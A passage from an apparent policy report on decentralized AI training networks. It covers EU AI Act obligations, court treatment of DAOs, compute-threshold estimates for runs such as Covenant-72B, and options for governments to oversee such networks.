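The Act exempts open-source providers from keeping technical documents for regulators, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

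To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the model's design and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model, and the provider can't charge for any of this. Covenant-72B's Apache licence appears to meet these conditions. Paying node owners in coins probably doesn't break the rule against charging, because the coins go to the people who train the model and don't come from its users.

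A licence can forbid some dangerous uses and still qualify, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A licence like BLOOM's, which forbids 13 uses, might therefore qualify, though the Commission would have to judge each restriction. An unextractable model would not qualify, because its weights stay secret and users pay for access. Members would therefore have the most paperwork under this design, which also gives them the most control over misuse.

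The EU AI Act's exemptions do not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU because their abilities match those of the most advanced models.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act sets the limit at whichever is higher, so a provider with almost no income could still be fined up to €15 million.

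Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers INTELLECT-1 but not Covenant-72B, which came out in 2026.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. It also says that the Commission has not yet requested official technical standards for general-purpose models. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead, but only following official standards would create a legal presumption that they comply. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle who the provider of a jointly trained model is.

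### How courts have treated groups that vote with tokens

American courts have already had to decide whether someone can sue a group that claims to be only software. The cases involved decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are run by votes of their token holders.

Ooki DAO ran a service on the Ethereum blockchain that let people bet on the prices of digital currencies with borrowed money. The company bZeroX had built the service and held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, alleged that bZeroX's founders expected the transfer to put the service beyond the reach of American law.

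The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that idea in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). The judge treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that acts together for a common purpose without registering as a company. The court had authority over it partly because token holders had voted while in the United States and the founders had promoted the service from there.

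A judge ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading (CFTC, 2023). The order also required web hosts and domain registrars to take its website offline. The law firm Ifrah Law points out that the judge did not order anyone to shut down the software on the blockchain. A similar order against a training network could remove the website that offers a model, but members would still have their copies.

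Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so the judge assumed the CFTC's allegations were true. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a DAO that defended itself would fare, although four outside groups submitted arguments on its side.

Lido DAO offers a service that helps people earn rewards by locking up Ethereum's currency, and keeps a share of them. Andrew Samuels, who lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms in the same federal district, arguing that the tokens were illegal unregistered securities. A company that appeared on Lido's behalf replied that Lido was only software. In November 2024 the judge disagreed, describing what Lido had allegedly done as "the actions of an entity run by people".

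The judge found that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. Under US law, people who run a business together for profit can form a partnership without meaning to. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts. If a court ordered a partnership of 20 people to pay $10 million and 19 of them were anonymous or penniless, the plaintiff could try to collect the full amount from the twentieth.

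According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), three of the four investors (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly) remained defendants because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they helped govern Lido. The judge dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged no such role.

According to DL News, this ruling only lets the lawsuit continue and does not set a precedent. The judge accepted that later evidence might show the investors were not partners. But Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* describes an earlier case in which another court found that token holders in Ooki DAO's predecessor could be partners.

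### What the cases suggest for voters and node owners

These cases concerned finance, so we can only infer how they apply to training networks. They suggest that a network can't avoid American courts just by having no office or registered company, particularly if some members vote from the United States.

People who make decisions and share in the profits appear to face the most legal risk. In Bittensor, that would include the three holders of the administrator key and perhaps the members of the planned councils. A node owner who earns coins for computing and never votes looks more like a supplier. Fractional ownership, as Long describes it, would blur that distinction, because everyone who supplied computing would own part of the model and help govern it, much as partners do in a business.

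How much voting makes someone responsible is still unclear. The law firm Proskauer notes that the CFTC defined Ooki DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. Another firm, Kramer Levin, doubts that the court meant this definition to decide who is liable, because it came up when the court was deciding whether the CFTC had properly served the lawsuit. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the same problem with Lido, where every token carries a vote.

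The uncertainty gives cautious members a reason not to vote. Their abstention would be bad for networks where a few large holders already decide most questions, because the members with the most to lose personally might be the ones who would have kept those holders in check.

### Legal forms a network can adopt

A group can reduce its members' risk by registering a legal entity before it starts work. Goldman's blog suggests a corporation or a limited liability partnership. Shareholders in a corporation can usually lose only what they invested. Members of a limited liability partnership can manage the business together without each being liable for all its debts.

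Some places also have legal forms designed for DAOs. The US state of Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, and in 2024 it added a nonprofit form for groups with at least 100 members. A network can also set up a foundation to sign contracts, employ staff and own the model's name. The foundation could act as the provider under the AI Act if it had enough control over the project to meet a provider's duties.

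None of these forms protects people from liability for their own wrongdoing. A member who knowingly planted a backdoor could not escape liability by blaming the foundation. Registration also gives regulators and courts an address, which helps people with a claim against the network but makes the network easier to stop. Some founders will see that as a reason not to register. The Opentensor Foundation's plan to dissolve would move Bittensor away from registration, and might leave the holders of its administrator key more exposed to liability.

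### Rules triggered by computing power

Regulators also need to decide which models deserve close attention. They often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using training compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it without seeing company secrets.

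The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A simple formula gives a good estimate for a language model:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

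For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more. Covenant-72B had 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

| Run | Estimated FLOP | Share of the EU threshold | Share of California's threshold |
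|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Psyche Consilience, copy tested | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.26% | 0.026% |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computing that would trigger the EU's strictest rules. This estimate could be somewhat low if the 1.1 trillion tokens include only accepted work, because the validator rejected almost a third of the updates that nodes sent. Counting everything would then raise the total to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, still well below the threshold. Covenant-72B and Consilience exceed the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose, while the other two fall below it.

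Covenant-72B's network would have needed more than five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at its actual speed. A larger model could reach that total with much less text. The trillion-parameter model that Teutonic announced would need 1.7 trillion tokens if it used every parameter to process each token.

A provider that expects to cross the EU threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. The last duty would be especially difficult in a permissionless network, where strangers own the machines. If each node held a complete copy of the model, the provider would have to secure those machines against their owners.

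Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods produce the same ability with less of it, and some models improve by using more compute on each answer. The Commission can therefore also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. Ansari found that no authority in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

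### Will these networks catch up?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that, as of December 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest commercial ones. The computing used was growing about 20-fold a year for decentralised runs and about fivefold for leading companies' runs, so the gap would shrink fourfold each year if both trends continued. Epoch AI calculated that decentralised runs would then take five and a half years to catch up, and judged that they were unlikely to do so this decade.

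Gathering enough chips is a bigger difficulty for peer-to-peer training networks than slow internet connections or wasted computing. Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main obstacle, because networks can still combine several ways of reducing traffic. Using many nodes does waste some computing. Going from one node to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

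Past projects give some idea of how many chips a network might attract. Epoch AI puts Folding@home's peak at 2.43 exaFLOPS, about twice Long's figure. A network running at that speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold but below California's. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

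Bitcoin's machines can't train models, so the Bitcoin figure shows only what a network might afford if its coin attracted as much investment as Bitcoin, which few coins have done. Folding@home is a better guide to what people will donate, although it benefited from the early months of the pandemic.

The peer-to-peer runs of 2026 don't show computing use still growing 20-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already reported for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B used much less. If leading companies' runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and the largest peer-to-peer runs has widened to a factor of several thousand. Macrocosmos's 100-billion-parameter models could change this conclusion, but their computing use can't be determined from their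 size alone.

### Do these networks undermine oversight?

Proposals to control AI through computing power often assume that anyone training a leading model needs a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Training across many sites weakens that assumption. In late 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers would know exactly how to avoid a rule requiring data centres to identify only their biggest customers. Developers could split a run across several data centres and stay below the limit at each one. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring and warn that cloud companies would struggle to detect it unless they shared information.

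Dividing a training run among many sites weakens limits on a single customer or site more than it weakens the EU's threshold, which counts all the computing that went into a model. If the Commission learns of a run divided among 70 sites, it can treat it the same as one in a single building.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated. They write in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for the largest runs, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and connecting large sites takes visible construction work. Heim and Pilz were mainly discussing companies with several data centres, but the argument also applies to networks of strangers, which have far fewer chips. They add that reinforcement learning could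 weaken the argument, because that kind of training needs less communication between sites.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman (2026) concludes that developers could use distributed training to avoid rules aimed at large clusters, so governments must design rules to detect and prevent this. Rahman recommends encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips, using forensic accounting to trace money, and setting limits on both the memory and the computing power of clusters. Barnett, at the same institute, adds that governments could lower the size at which clusters need monitoring or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower size threshold would bring more ordinary owners under supervision, and a skilled operator might disguise the traffic.

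These measures mainly target people who want to hide. A regulator could easily have found Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, because both were public projects that invited people to join, and Bittensor records its payments on a public ledger.

### The case for leaving them alone

While these networks train models far weaker than the leading ones, a rule against the networks may add costs without making anyone much safer, because stronger open models are already available. This reasoning underlies the marginal-risk test that Kryś and colleagues suggest.

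Regulation could also do harm. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that a fixed compute threshold catches more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper. Raising the threshold protects them, but then the rule misses small models that have become as capable as older large ones. Ball reports that models with 8 billion parameters took 18 months to match the original GPT-4 on important tests, though GPT-4 was more than 200 times larger. Strict rules might also drive developers to work in secret, and governments would then know less about their work. Ball would rather governments prepare for widely available AI than try to control who trains it.

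Spreading control has possible benefits too. Universities with a few hundred chips each could combine them to build models that none could train alone. Epoch AI expects decentralised networks to produce larger open models, though still behind the leading ones. Kryś and colleagues point to private data, such as conversations and recordings from cars, that owners won't hand to a big company but might use for training on their own machines. The resulting models could suit local needs better, and countries could work together without sending their citizens' data abroad.

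The networks of 2025 and 2026 have so far provided little evidence of these benefits. They trained mostly on public text, and their organisers kept control of the important decisions. But a strict rule today could stop people from finding out whether the benefits are real.

The main weakness of this case is that a network can trail the leaders and still become dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, in about 16 months to five years, a training run the size of Covenant-72B could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Other people would have had similar models for some time by then. Whether that makes the network harmless depends on whether defences against misuse have improved in the meantime, so governments that wait would need to keep checking that they have.

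### Where could a government step in?

A government that decides to act can choose among several groups, each of which covers a different part of a network.

| Point of intervention | What a government could do | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Restrict exports, track sales, and later measure use on the chip itself | Chips already sold, and ordinary graphics cards | Export controls exist; measurement on chips is years away |
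| Cloud hosts | Check customers' identities and examine billing records | Machines that members own | Records exist now; wider identity checks could follow soon |
| Developers | Require documents and tests, and fine those who don't comply | Groups with no coordinator | In force in the EU |
| Token exchanges | Stop customers from trading a network's coin | Volunteers, and trading run by software | Untried in the runs described here |
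| Deployers | Regulate companies that build the model into products | People who run it privately | Partly in force in the EU |

**Chips** are the hardest part of a network to replace. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments can track new ones much more easily than those already sold. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay useful, because training over the internet needs at least as many chips as training in one place. Controls on data-centre chips would have affected Covenant-72B much more than Pluralis-8B, because each Covenant-72B node needed about eight of them, while Pluralis-8B's contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari warns that a chip's owner could tamper with them.

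**Cloud hosts** already record which chips each customer rents and for how long. Software can also use power and network data to recognise AI training, with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tried to fool it. When training is rare, though, most of the jobs it flags can be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training and the software misclassified 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, it would correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495. Accuracy falls when a run is spread across several providers, as it would be in most decentralised networks.

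**Developers** are the most practical target for existing networks, because each network has a company that organised the training run and could change it. Targeting them works only during training, since fining a company afterwards doesn't remove published weights from circulation.

**Token exchanges** matter because node owners need ordinary money to pay for electricity and chips. If the main exchanges stopped trading TAO, its price would probably fall, and many nodes would leave. But this would punish every Bittensor subnet for the actions of one, and owners could still trade through software such as the service Ooki DAO ran. It would also have little effect on a volunteer project like sahajBERT.

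Regulators can still reach **deployers** after a model's release, even if nobody can identify its developers. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a product there as the model's provider. That gives companies a reason to avoid models with unknown origins or missing documents. The rule doesn't affect someone who runs a copy at home, so it offers the least protection against people who intend harm.
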